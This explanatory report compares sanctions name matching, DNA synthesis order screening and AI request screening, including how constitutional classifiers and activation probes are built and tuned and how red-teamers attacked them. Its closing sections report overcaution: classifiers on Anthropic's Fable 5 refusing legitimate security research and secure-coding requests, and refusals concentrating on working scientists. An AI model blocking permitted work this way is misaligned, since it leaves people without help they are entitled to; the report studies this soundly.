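| Tanya, Tonya | Yes | 0.867 | 0.880 |
| Dwayne, Duane | Yes | 0.822 | 0.840 |
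| Jones, Johnson | No | 0.790 | 0.832 |
| Gaddafi, Qadhafi | Yes | 0.810 | 0.810 |

At a threshold of 0.85, the software would miss Dwayne and Gaddafi under their other spellings but would still match Michael to Michelle. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would catch all four true variants, but someone named Johnson would then trigger an alert for a listed Jones. A threshold above 0.921 would stop Michael from matching Michelle but would miss three of the four variants. Using full names does not remove the problem, because Michelle Brown and Michael Brown score 0.956.

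A better formula could put some of these pairs in the right order, but no comparison of names alone can distinguish the two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenSanctions Pairs* that the men have different fathers and different national identity numbers, but software that OpenSanctions used to run gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

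Census matching adds up evidence from several fields. In a 1995 test in Oakland, California, agreement on first name added 4.34 points to a pair's total, and disagreement on year of birth took off 4.17. A near match such as Martha and Marhta added 4.06. *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (Winkler, 2006) describes a rule with two cut-offs. The software accepts pairs that score above the upper cut-off, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. The method can also give more weight to agreement on a rare surname than on "Smith".

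Some sanctions software now works in a similar way. OpenSanctions' current default algorithm lowers a match's score if the country, date of birth, gender or address differs. This helps most when a bank checks its own customers, because it knows their dates of birth. A payment message, like the furniture shop's, may not include a date of birth.

### How firms choose a threshold

For its first decade, OFAC's public search compared the whole name using Jaro-Winkler, then split the name into parts and compared these using both Jaro-Winkler and Soundex (OFAC, *Sanctions List Search Tool*). It displayed the higher of the two resulting scores. Only the name affected the score, and users set the minimum score with a slider. In January 2021 OFAC added another algorithm. OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) warned that results might change and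 advised anyone who had tested the old version to test again.

OFAC does not recommend a threshold. It says users must choose one based on their own assessment of risk, because the facts of each search are different (OFAC, 2014). According to Thomson Reuters' help page *DPS Search Engine*, most customers of that search engine set their threshold at 80 percent. OpenSanctions uses 0.7 by default and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for sanctions screening where false matches are a particular concern.

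Scores from different algorithms are not comparable because each algorithm has its own scale. One of OpenSanctions' older algorithms gives much lower scores than its predecessor, and the documentation suggests a threshold of 0.5 for it. A bank that says it screens at 85 therefore reveals little about how strict it is unless it also names the algorithm and shows what that setting catches.

In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, tested one common matching method. Huyut took 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU sanctions lists and created 12,200 fictional customers. Of these, 1,200 represented listed people, with names either copied exactly or altered in ways a Turkish bank might encounter. The software normalised the names and compared them using a token-set score with a threshold of 85. Huyut then added embeddings, which are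 numerical representations produced by a language model, so that the software could compare names written in different alphabets.

| How the customer's name appeared | Found at a threshold of 85 | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as listed | 100% | 100% |
| Different word order or a missing part | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish version of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
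| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

The method handled typing errors and changes in word order almost perfectly, but it missed nearly a third of listed people whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Embeddings found 22 more listed people in total and raised 1,560 more alerts.

### Language models as matchers

A language model can use knowledge that a spelling formula lacks, for example that "Int'l" means "International" or that two similar street names belong to different streets. Allen and Hatfield tested whether this improves matching. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses in ten countries, including the United States, Germany and Spain, from OFAC's lists as of March 2025. They paired each one with an identical copy, a plausible variant, a similar name or address that should not match, and an unrelated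 one, which gave them 2,756 pairs. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help write the variants and the similar non-matches, and reviewed its output.

They gave the pairs to eight models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four families (Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova), and asked for a score from 0 to 100. For comparison, they used edit distance, Jaro-Winkler, token sort and token set. They also built a stronger baseline that normalised the text and chose among several fuzzy methods based on name length.

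Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false matches than this stronger baseline and detected 11 percent more true matches. The smaller models produced 80 percent fewer false matches, with the same gain in detection. The choice of baseline considerably affected the gain in detection, but had much less effect on the reduction in false matches. The models detected 40 percent more true matches than the average fuzzy method did on unprocessed text, but normalisation alone cut that advantage to about 17 percent. A short table of abbreviations could therefore supply much of the models' apparent advantage in detection.

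The choice of threshold also affected the models less. The fuzzy methods gave variants of a name about the same scores as similar names that were not matches, so raising the threshold removed false matches but also many true ones. The models mostly gave scores below 10 or above 90, and moving the threshold between 80 and 95 made little difference.

The larger language models were much slower, taking an average of three minutes to make 400 comparisons that the fuzzy methods completed in about seven milliseconds. At that rate, a language model would take about 53 minutes to compare one customer with all 7,103 entries in Huyut's list, one after another. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade, in which the software accepted identical strings at once, rejected pairs with a fuzzy score below 45, accepted those above 98 and sent only the rest to a language model. This cut the larger models'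 running time by 45 percent with almost no change in accuracy. Using only the fastest model halved the time again, to about an eighth of a second per pair. Allen and Hatfield think that payments will need something like this, while slower work such as opening accounts could rely more on the models.

### From test pairs to live payments

Half of the pairs in the Federal Reserve test were true matches. Almost none are in a bank's payments, so the test does not measure what share of a bank's alerts would be genuine. The 92 percent reduction might still hold for a bank, but only if the innocent names that its software wrongly flags resemble the ones that GPT-4o helped to write. The test also compared names in pairs, whereas a bank checks each customer against the whole list. If a model wrongly matched one pair in 10,000 and its errors were independent, about half of innocent customers would trigger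 an alert against a list of 7,103 entries.

The detection gain is even harder to generalise to real screening. The researchers left out personal names and chose countries whose languages and alphabets they could check, so the study provides little evidence about transliteration, the problem in the Bank of Scotland case. A language model may also recognise variants more easily when another language model wrote them, although the researchers kept GPT-4o out of the main comparison to limit this effect. To learn how many listed people a system misses in practice, a bank would have to investigate a sample of the payments that raised no alert, and the sample would have to be very large to include any missed matches.

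Tests on real records address part of this objection. Smith and colleagues used 755,540 pairs of records from the work of OpenSanctions' analysts, covering people, companies and ships, among others. An older rule-based matcher found 99.4 percent of the true matches, but only 84.5 percent of the pairs it accepted were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 91.3 percent, while GPT-4o's was 99.0 percent. The models' main weakness was names in different scripts. However, 77 percent of the pairs were matches, so answering "match" every time would have scored an F1 of 87 percent.

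Huyut tested language models on personal names at the later step of clearing alerts. Three models that a bank could run on its own computers received the customer's details, the list entry and a written policy. Of the 1,653 innocent customers who had triggered alerts, the models passed on between 7 and 206 for further investigation, compared with 298 for a simple rule based on date of birth. The models wrongly cleared between 1.6 and 2.2 percent of the listed customers who had triggered an alert, while the rule cleared none. These percentages exclude 21 of the fictional listed customers, who Huyut later discovered had been given the wrong kind of birth date. With those 21 included, the models had appeared to miss no more listed people than the rule, within the margin Huyut had set in advance.

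## How DNA orders are screened

A bank has to work from names, but a DNA supplier can check the product as well as the customer, because customers must send the exact sequence they want made. For this reason, *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Institute for Progress think tank, calls synthetic DNA the most promising point at which to intervene.

Suppliers take much of their procedure from voluntary guidance that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2010. The guidance covers how to screen the customer and the sequence, and what to do about an alert.

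### Checking the customer

The 2010 guidance asked suppliers to verify each customer's identity and look for "red flags", signs that the buyer, the use or the destination might be improper. For foreign orders, suppliers also had to check the customer against government lists of prohibited and sanctioned parties, the same search a bank makes.

American, British, international and industry rules have converged on a two-level check, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (2026). Suppliers verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, they also verify that the customer is a legitimate user of such material and has a legitimate use for this order. Resellers complicate these checks because the buyer may not be the user. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry group, sell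 DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller only if the reseller identifies the end users and shows that they comply with the rules.

HHS had published a draft of this guidance in November 2009, and some commenters wanted the government to supply an allowlist of approved customers. As Epstein and colleagues recount, HHS refused because suppliers would have had to share their customer lists and the allowlist would have needed constant updating. In 2020, HHS asked for comments on revising the guidance, and respondents again suggested an allowlist, along with a new idea, a government denylist of restricted people.

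### What "best match" means

To the software, an order is a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA. (In double-stranded DNA each nucleotide has a partner, so 200 base pairs and 200 nucleotides describe the same length.)

Under the best-match rule, the software searches a large database for the entry that matches each stretch of the order with the highest percent identity, meaning the largest share of identical letters. The usual database is GenBank, the US National Institutes of Health's collection of published sequences. The software also runs the same search on the proteins the stretch could encode. It raises an alert if the closest entry belongs to a regulated organism or toxin and no unregulated organism matches equally well. In the United States, an organism or toxin is regulated if it is on the government's list of Select Agents and Toxins or on the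 Commerce Control List, which restricts exports.

Suppose a stretch of the ordered DNA is 99 percent identical to part of a regulated bacterium and 94 percent identical to the same part of a harmless relative. The regulated bacterium is the best match, so a person must review the order. If both scores were 99 percent, the stretch would not be distinctive of the regulated bacterium, and the software would raise no alert.

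Name matching relies on a similarity threshold, whereas best match depends on which entry ranks first. In 2010 some commenters asked for something closer to the bank's method, with software reporting every organism above a set level of similarity. HHS declined because this would have needed far more expert review, and any level chosen to prompt a follow-up would have been arbitrary.

Best match also means nobody has to compile a list of dangerous genes, because the law already names the organisms and scientists keep adding to GenBank. The drawback is the cost of the experts who interpret the results. In 2009 two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing the experts with an automatic comparison against a preselected list of worrying sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper but less comprehensive, and they withdrew the proposal within months under criticism. IGSC members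 now compare orders with both the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and at least one general database such as GenBank.

A supplier can buy screening as a service, build its own software or use a free tool. SecureDNA, which began as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is free and screens orders in encrypted form, so customers do not have to reveal their designs. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers another free tool, whose code is public.

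### What happens after an alert

Under the IGSC's protocol, an expert reviews the alert and either accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. These checks mostly cover what the DNA is for and whether that use fits the customer's work. A customer with no institution or publications can offer references. Under the 2010 guidance, a supplier that still has doubts should contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. HHS decided not to give refused customers an appeal, reasoning that suppliers already reserve the right to turn down orders for many reasons.

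These reviews account for a growing share of the cost of DNA, because the price per nucleotide has fallen steadily while biologists' time has not become cheaper. In 2020 suppliers told HHS that one of the best ways to reduce the burden would be a government database of sequences to screen against, with notes on each entry.

### From 200 nucleotides to 50

The draft of the 2010 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA at least 200 base pairs long. Some commenters called that minimum too short, and others called it arbitrary. HHS agreed that it was arbitrary, and the final version asked suppliers to screen every order of double-stranded DNA, but only for sequences of concern at least 200 base pairs long. Later policies lowered that minimum.

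| US policy | Legal force | Length screened | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Voluntary | 200 base pairs, double-stranded DNA only | 8 years |
| 2023 guidance | Voluntary | 50 nucleotides, DNA and RNA | 3 years, or 8 if possible |
| 2024 framework | Condition of federal research funding, with suppliers vouching for themselves | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | At least 3 years |
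| 2026 policy (NSTM-6) | Condition of federal research funding, with government verification | 50 nucleotides | At least 8 years |

Most respondents in 2020 favoured a screening length of 40 to 50 bases. Screening shorter stretches produces more false matches, because a short stretch is more likely than a long one to resemble something dangerous by chance. In 2006, suppliers had given this risk as a reason for not screening short pieces of DNA.

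The first stage of the 2024 framework was due on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and President Trump ordered the framework's replacement nine days later. The order allowed 90 days for the new policy, but it took 18 months. In the meantime, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for preparedness, said that agencies would "revise or replace" the framework. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which rules applied. Some thought the voluntary 2023 guidance was back in force, and others thought the framework had already abolished it.

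### Dangerous organisms or dangerous functions

The length of the window matters less than which sequences the software searches for. The 2010 guidance defined a sequence of concern by the organism it came from. This definition is easy to apply, and HHS also argued that it would be odd to restrict pieces of an unregulated organism's DNA when nobody needs a permit to acquire the organism itself.

Most of a dangerous organism's genes don't make it dangerous. Like its harmless relatives, a pathogen has to copy its DNA, build proteins and feed itself, and it often uses very similar genes to do so. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* (2024) explains that particular molecules let pathogens exploit a host, and that some strains of dangerous species lack them. When a supplier screens for whole organisms, any ordinary gene with a few distinctive DNA letters can therefore raise an alert.

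Godbold and co-authors argued in 2025 for limiting sequences of concern to those with a demonstrated role in causing disease. Suppliers' experts would then no longer have to question customers about genes that nobody has linked to harm. Epstein and colleagues connect this argument to a change in the 2024 framework. Its April draft covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism or toxin, but after objections the September version covered only those known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advised suppliers that they could treat the other sequences as "exempted sequences".

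This approach requires evidence that is incomplete and sometimes unreliable. In 2010 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence whether it would cause disease. Experiments can show what a gene does, but researchers have not studied every gene of every pathogen, and a gene without a known function may still be harmful. Published labels can also mislead. *Annotation of Functions* notes that researchers have called ordinary metabolic and structural genes "virulence factors" because a pathogen needs them to survive in its host. A list based on that term would include many of the harmless genes that the functional approach was meant to exclude.

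Advocates of wider lists argue that harmful sequences also occur in organisms the government does not regulate. Respondents to HHS in 2020 generally agreed that screening should extend beyond regulated organisms. The 2023 guidance recommended that, as soon as practical, suppliers also treat sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity as sequences of concern, even when they come from unregulated organisms. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* (Laird and colleagues, 2025) supports the move to defining sequences of concern by function and warns that a match with an unregulated organism does not prove that a sequence is benign.

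Listing by function can shorten the list by dropping the harmless genes of regulated organisms, and can also lengthen it by adding the harmful genes of unregulated ones. Someone could consistently support both changes. The two camps mainly disagree over what to do when nobody knows what a gene does. Treating it as safe could let a dangerous sequence through, but treating it as suspect means questioning many legitimate customers. As a compromise, a 2022 draft of the HHS guidance accepted published experiments as evidence of harm and, where there were none, similarity to a sequence whose function scientists had verified.

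Until someone settles the matter, suppliers have to use their own judgement. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues that the official definitions are vague, so suppliers may break the rules by being too lenient or lose customers by being too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned in 2010 that a government database of dangerous sequences would be expensive and would probably fall behind the science. Her concern still applies, but without such a database each supplier has had to answer the same questions separately.

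### How well the screening tools perform

Laird and colleagues ran a blinded test of several screening tools on a set of sequences from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement standards. Every tool detected more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern (its sensitivity) and classified more than 97 percent of all the sequences correctly.

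Some of the apparent errors were disagreements about which sequences should be flagged. NIST had labelled the sequences under the older rule, based on organisms and stretches of 200 base pairs. Some tools already screened shorter stretches or screened partly by function, so they raised alerts that the test counted as false matches but that might be correct under a stricter policy.

*Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (2026) compared four screening systems on a much larger collection of 1.1 million sequences, including pathogens and toxins under export control, their uncontrolled relatives, common laboratory organisms and artificial constructs. The four systems agreed on more than 80 percent of the sequences. This looks much worse than the NIST result partly because the measures are different. If four tools were each right 95 percent of the time and erred independently,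 all four would agree on only about 81 percent of sequences. The larger collection also contained many close relatives of dangerous organisms, where disagreement is most likely.

The researchers then worked with outside experts on a rubric for deciding what software should flag. It now covers viruses that could cause a human pandemic, controlled toxins and some important classes of low-risk genes. This is good progress on the dispute over whether to flag DNA by organism or by function, though these are probably among the easier cases.

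None of these figures shows what share of harmless orders would trigger an alert in ordinary business. Accuracy counts false matches and missed matches together, and the test collections, like those for name matching, contain far more true matches than real orders do.

A tool's score is also a poor guide to the supplier using it. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies for a 2024 study and found that the sensitivity of screening and the ways of monitoring it varied between them. They blamed the lack of standardised oversight.

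### The November 2026 policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). It replaces the 2024 framework and, once fully in force, will supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from "Adherent Suppliers". The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

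The policy therefore puts an allowlist of suppliers on top of a denylist of sequences. HHS will publish the list of Adherent Suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff. To qualify, a supplier must meet these conditions, alone or jointly with other companies:

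- It sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified.
- It carries out know-your-customer checks.
- It reports flagged orders to the federal authorities.
- It keeps its screening records and its exchanges with customers for at least eight years.

The biggest change from 2024 is that suppliers can no longer just declare that they comply. NIST will write the standards for screening and for verification, and will test both screeners and suppliers by trying to defeat them. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NIST will therefore have to settle the dispute over organisms and functions, and its choice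 will determine much of the suppliers' workload.

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were asked to report suspicious orders. Under NSTM-6, verified screeners will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report any concerns they cannot resolve. NIST will standardise the deadlines and procedures. How useful the direct reports are will depend on how many are false matches, since the FBI could receive many alerts about legitimate research.

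A benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The rule covers only newly made machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer to exchange or buy back older ones but does not require it.

The penalties fall mainly on those who receive federal money. NSTM-6 ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

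The government will phase the requirements in over 340 days, so the policy should be fully in force by about 11 October 2027. Suppliers cannot use a verified screener until NIST has verified one, and NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that the money will arrive in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, but he finds some key terms unclear and expects much extra work for biosafety officers.

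### Privately funded buyers and the bills in Congress

NSTM-6 does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who buy DNA without federal money. Its text says agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that nothing in the policy enforces this.

The size of the gap is uncertain. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework*, but this figure doesn't measure the share of DNA orders that lack federal funding, let alone their share of the risk. Many private buyers will also use suppliers that serve universities, and those suppliers may find it simpler to screen everyone. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, predicted that a funding rule would give companies a strong incentive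 to comply, because federally funded researchers were a large part of the market. The incentive is much weaker for a supplier with only private customers, which can save money by not screening.

Some sceptics regard screening as largely for show, since institutions that receive federal grants already oversee their researchers' work. If they are right, NSTM-6 adds least where it applies. Their argument does not extend to private buyers who have no such institution overseeing them, which makes the gap more awkward.

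Closing the gap would require legislation. The Cotton and Klobuchar bill, S. 3741, would apply to every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States. The Commerce Department would write the list of sequences of concern, paying special attention to those that could create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, which was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

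NTI wants Congress to combine the two. Its preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the buyer is. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test the screeners, including on AI-designed sequences. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

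Earlier proposals show that support for screening does not guarantee a law. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* lists three with overlapping aims. One would have NIST develop technical standards, another would make screening mandatory and restrict federal agencies to verified suppliers, and the third would set screening requirements and guidance for suppliers. The third became part of a Senate pandemic preparedness package in 2023. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) count 18 federal actions since 2022, including reports, letters and bills as well as binding measures. They blame congressional gridlock and warn that a mandate could favour large suppliers.

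An act of Congress would last longer than NSTM-6, because a future president can rewrite executive policy, as happened to the 2024 framework. NSTM-6 also calls for a review at least every four years.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission has proposed a legal duty to screen DNA orders regardless of who pays for the research. The United States has no such duty, and neither does Britain, though Britain has detailed guidance.

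| | United States (NSTM-6) | European Union (proposed Biotech Act) | United Kingdom (2024 guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force in stages until October 2027 | Under negotiation, with adoption expected in 2027 | Voluntary |
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their suppliers | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Nobody, though it addresses all suppliers and users |
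| Who checks | NIST verifies screeners | Member states audit suppliers according to risk | No comparable enforcement |
| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding for up to five years | Fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue | None |

The Commission's December 2025 proposal also covers benchtop synthesizers. Customers who order these machines or sequences of concern would have to show that they are legitimate. Suppliers would pay the fines, while the American penalties described by NTI mostly affect a buyer's eligibility for federal money.

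The British guidance of October 2024 resembles the American guidance of 2023. It defines a sequence of concern as one that contributes to disease or toxicity and is also a best match to a regulated organism or toxin, with an exception for sequences that also occur in unregulated ones. Suppliers verify identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. For some organisms, customers must also prove that they can legally have the sequence. The government has said it would consider making screening mandatory, according to ARI (2026), a US campaign group.

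Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US accounts for 30 to 40 percent of worldwide synthetic DNA purchases. They suggest that US requirements could affect roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. That estimate fits a law covering the whole market better than it fits NSTM-6, which a foreign supplier can ignore if it has no federally funded customers. Still, large suppliers have reasons to screen without a national mandate. China has no such mandate, but BGI, one of its biggest suppliers, belongs to the IGSC and attests that it screens its orders.

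## How requests to AI models are screened

AI companies use several methods to check users' requests and their models' answers. The simplest methods compare a text or image with the entries on a list, much as a bank compares customers' names with a sanctions list. Checks for weapons and hacking start from a written list of topics, but use a trained classifier to compare requests and answers with those topics.

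### Blocked words and image fingerprints

A keyword filter raises an alert whenever a listed word or phrase appears. It is fast and costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can see which entry caused the alert. But one word is poor evidence of what a request is for. A filter that blocked "ricin", the name of a plant poison, would stop both a crime novelist and a doctor treating a poisoned patient, and it would miss any harmful request that didn't use the word.

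Fingerprint lists do a narrower job better. Online services use them to find known images of child sexual abuse. Software converts each uploaded image into a short string, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that reviewers have already confirmed as illegal. The service does not have to store the illegal images. Changing a single pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, so services use hashes that stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. As with name matching, services then need a threshold for how similar two hashes must be to count as a match.

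The method works because each known image is a fixed object, and possessing it is illegal for almost anyone, whatever the reason. A newly made image is not on the list, so it needs some other check. Requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack have no fixed form, and many people who make them have a good reason.

### What is still a list

In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories used by the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model. "Dual use" here means useful for both attack and defence.

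| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses) | Block until there are better controls on who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
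| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, security training | Allow |

This is a list in the ordinary sense. People wrote it, outsiders can read it and object to an entry, and Anthropic can change it. One entry depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so the same request could move from blocked to allowed as those models improve.

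The classifier, however, scores each request using patterns it learned from examples rather than looking it up in a list, so nobody can point to an entry that matched. At launch, Fable 5 users were told only that its safeguards had flagged a message as related to cybersecurity or biology, according to Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*.

Changes to the list also take effect more slowly than on a sanctions list, where a new entry applies at once. When Anthropic decided to narrow its biology categories in the summer of 2026, it spent several weeks consulting experts, rewriting the rules, producing new examples, and retraining and testing the classifier.

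### From written categories to a trained classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic first built such a system. They call the written list a constitution. Their version for chemical weapons worked like this:

1. The researchers wrote categories of restricted and permitted content. Purifying restricted chemicals was in the first group, and explaining high-school chemistry was in the second. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would have refused far more harmless requests.
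2. A language model without the usual training to refuse wrote requests across all the categories, along with answers to them. The categories supplied the labels, so nobody had to collect real requests from would-be attackers.
3. Software produced more examples by translating and rephrasing these, and by imitating known attempts to get past safeguards.
4. The researchers trained two small language models on the examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer while the main model is writing it.
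5. They chose the thresholds that caught the most test attacks while keeping false matches within fixed limits. For instance, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

After every token (a word or part of a word), the output check gives a new score for whether the finished answer would be harmful. If the score rises above the threshold, the system cuts the answer off. This lets the company show answers as the model writes them, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared.

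In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95 percent of attacks that were not in the classifiers' training data, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. In May 2025 Anthropic began using safeguards of this kind under an internal standard that required them to withstand "persistent attempts" at misuse.

### A cheap check, then a careful one

The 2025 system used separate classifiers for requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced them with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request, because some answers make sense only in that context. The new classifier was more accurate but needed 50 percent more computing, so the researchers put a first check in front of it that needs much less.

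The check that takes less computation is called a probe. For every token it writes, a model produces large sets of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

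When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from a small Claude model. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score passes a second threshold, the system blocks the exchange. The probe's threshold can be low, because its alerts lead only to a closer look. Allen and Hatfield used the same idea to make language models affordable for sanctions screening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that OpenAI's safeguards also begin with a fast model, which checks whether the content is about biology. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to a 2001 method for detecting objects in photographs, in which a first layer discarded most of the negatives using little computation.

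Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of queries to the second check, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 would go to the second check and 500 would be refused.

Anthropic now uses the same arrangement for cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. Most versions of the product send blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so someone whose request is wrongly blocked usually still gets an answer, unlike a laboratory whose DNA order is refused. Anthropic also monitors use afterwards, and AI companies can suspend accounts that repeatedly break the rules.

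### How much ordinary traffic is refused

Anthropic measured all of these figures on its own products.

| System | Subjects covered | How much it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44 percent of traffic |
| Improved 2025 method | The same | About 1.74 percent of traffic |
| Improved 2025 method | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than the model alone |
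| Two-stage system, January 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05 percent of queries |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Mainly cybersecurity and biology | Less than 5 percent of sessions on average |

The prototype's rate was so high because the researchers had set it up to prioritize resisting attacks over almost everything else. The 0.38 figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it reflects only about 19 extra refusals and could easily have been somewhat higher or lower.

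The last two rows differ about a hundredfold, but one counts queries and the other counts sessions. If each query had an independent 0.05 percent chance of being stopped, a session of 100 queries would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one stop. Fable 5's safeguards were probably much stricter, since they covered more subjects and Anthropic had deliberately made them broad, but the two numbers alone don't show how much stricter. The Fable 5 figure is from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

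A refusal rate is only an upper limit on the rate of false matches, because some of the refused requests were harmful. If the two-stage system refused 0.05 percent of queries, it wrongly refused at most 0.05 percent.

But even when the average refusal rate is very low, a few users can be refused often. Suppose one query in 200 came from a working biologist and all of the refusals fell on those queries. An overall rate of 0.05 percent would then mean that 10 percent of biologists' queries were refused. Actual refusals are less concentrated than this, but there are signs of a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

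### Computing costs

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the improved 2025 system added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. The two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used 3.5 percent as much computing as an earlier pair of classifiers. If that earlier pair also added about 24 percent, the two-stage system would add less than 1 percent to the model's computing, which is low enough for a company to screen every conversation.

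The saving does not seem to have weakened the safeguards. People Anthropic invited to attack the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the earlier pair. In about 198,000 attempts on the two-stage system, they found one, compared with about four expected at the earlier rate. This suggests an improvement, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Researchers refused legitimate work

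When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Security researchers complained within days. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said Fable rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, told TechCrunch that Fable treated a request for secure code as security work and sent it to a weaker model. The safeguards seemed to him to be based on keywords.

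Anthropic's published design uses a classifier rather than a keyword filter, though the two can look alike from the outside if the classifier's margin is wide enough. The classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The list it published in July puts secure coding under benign use, so Suiche's example was a false match by the company's own standard. Complaints like these show what kinds of work the safeguards interrupted, but not how often.

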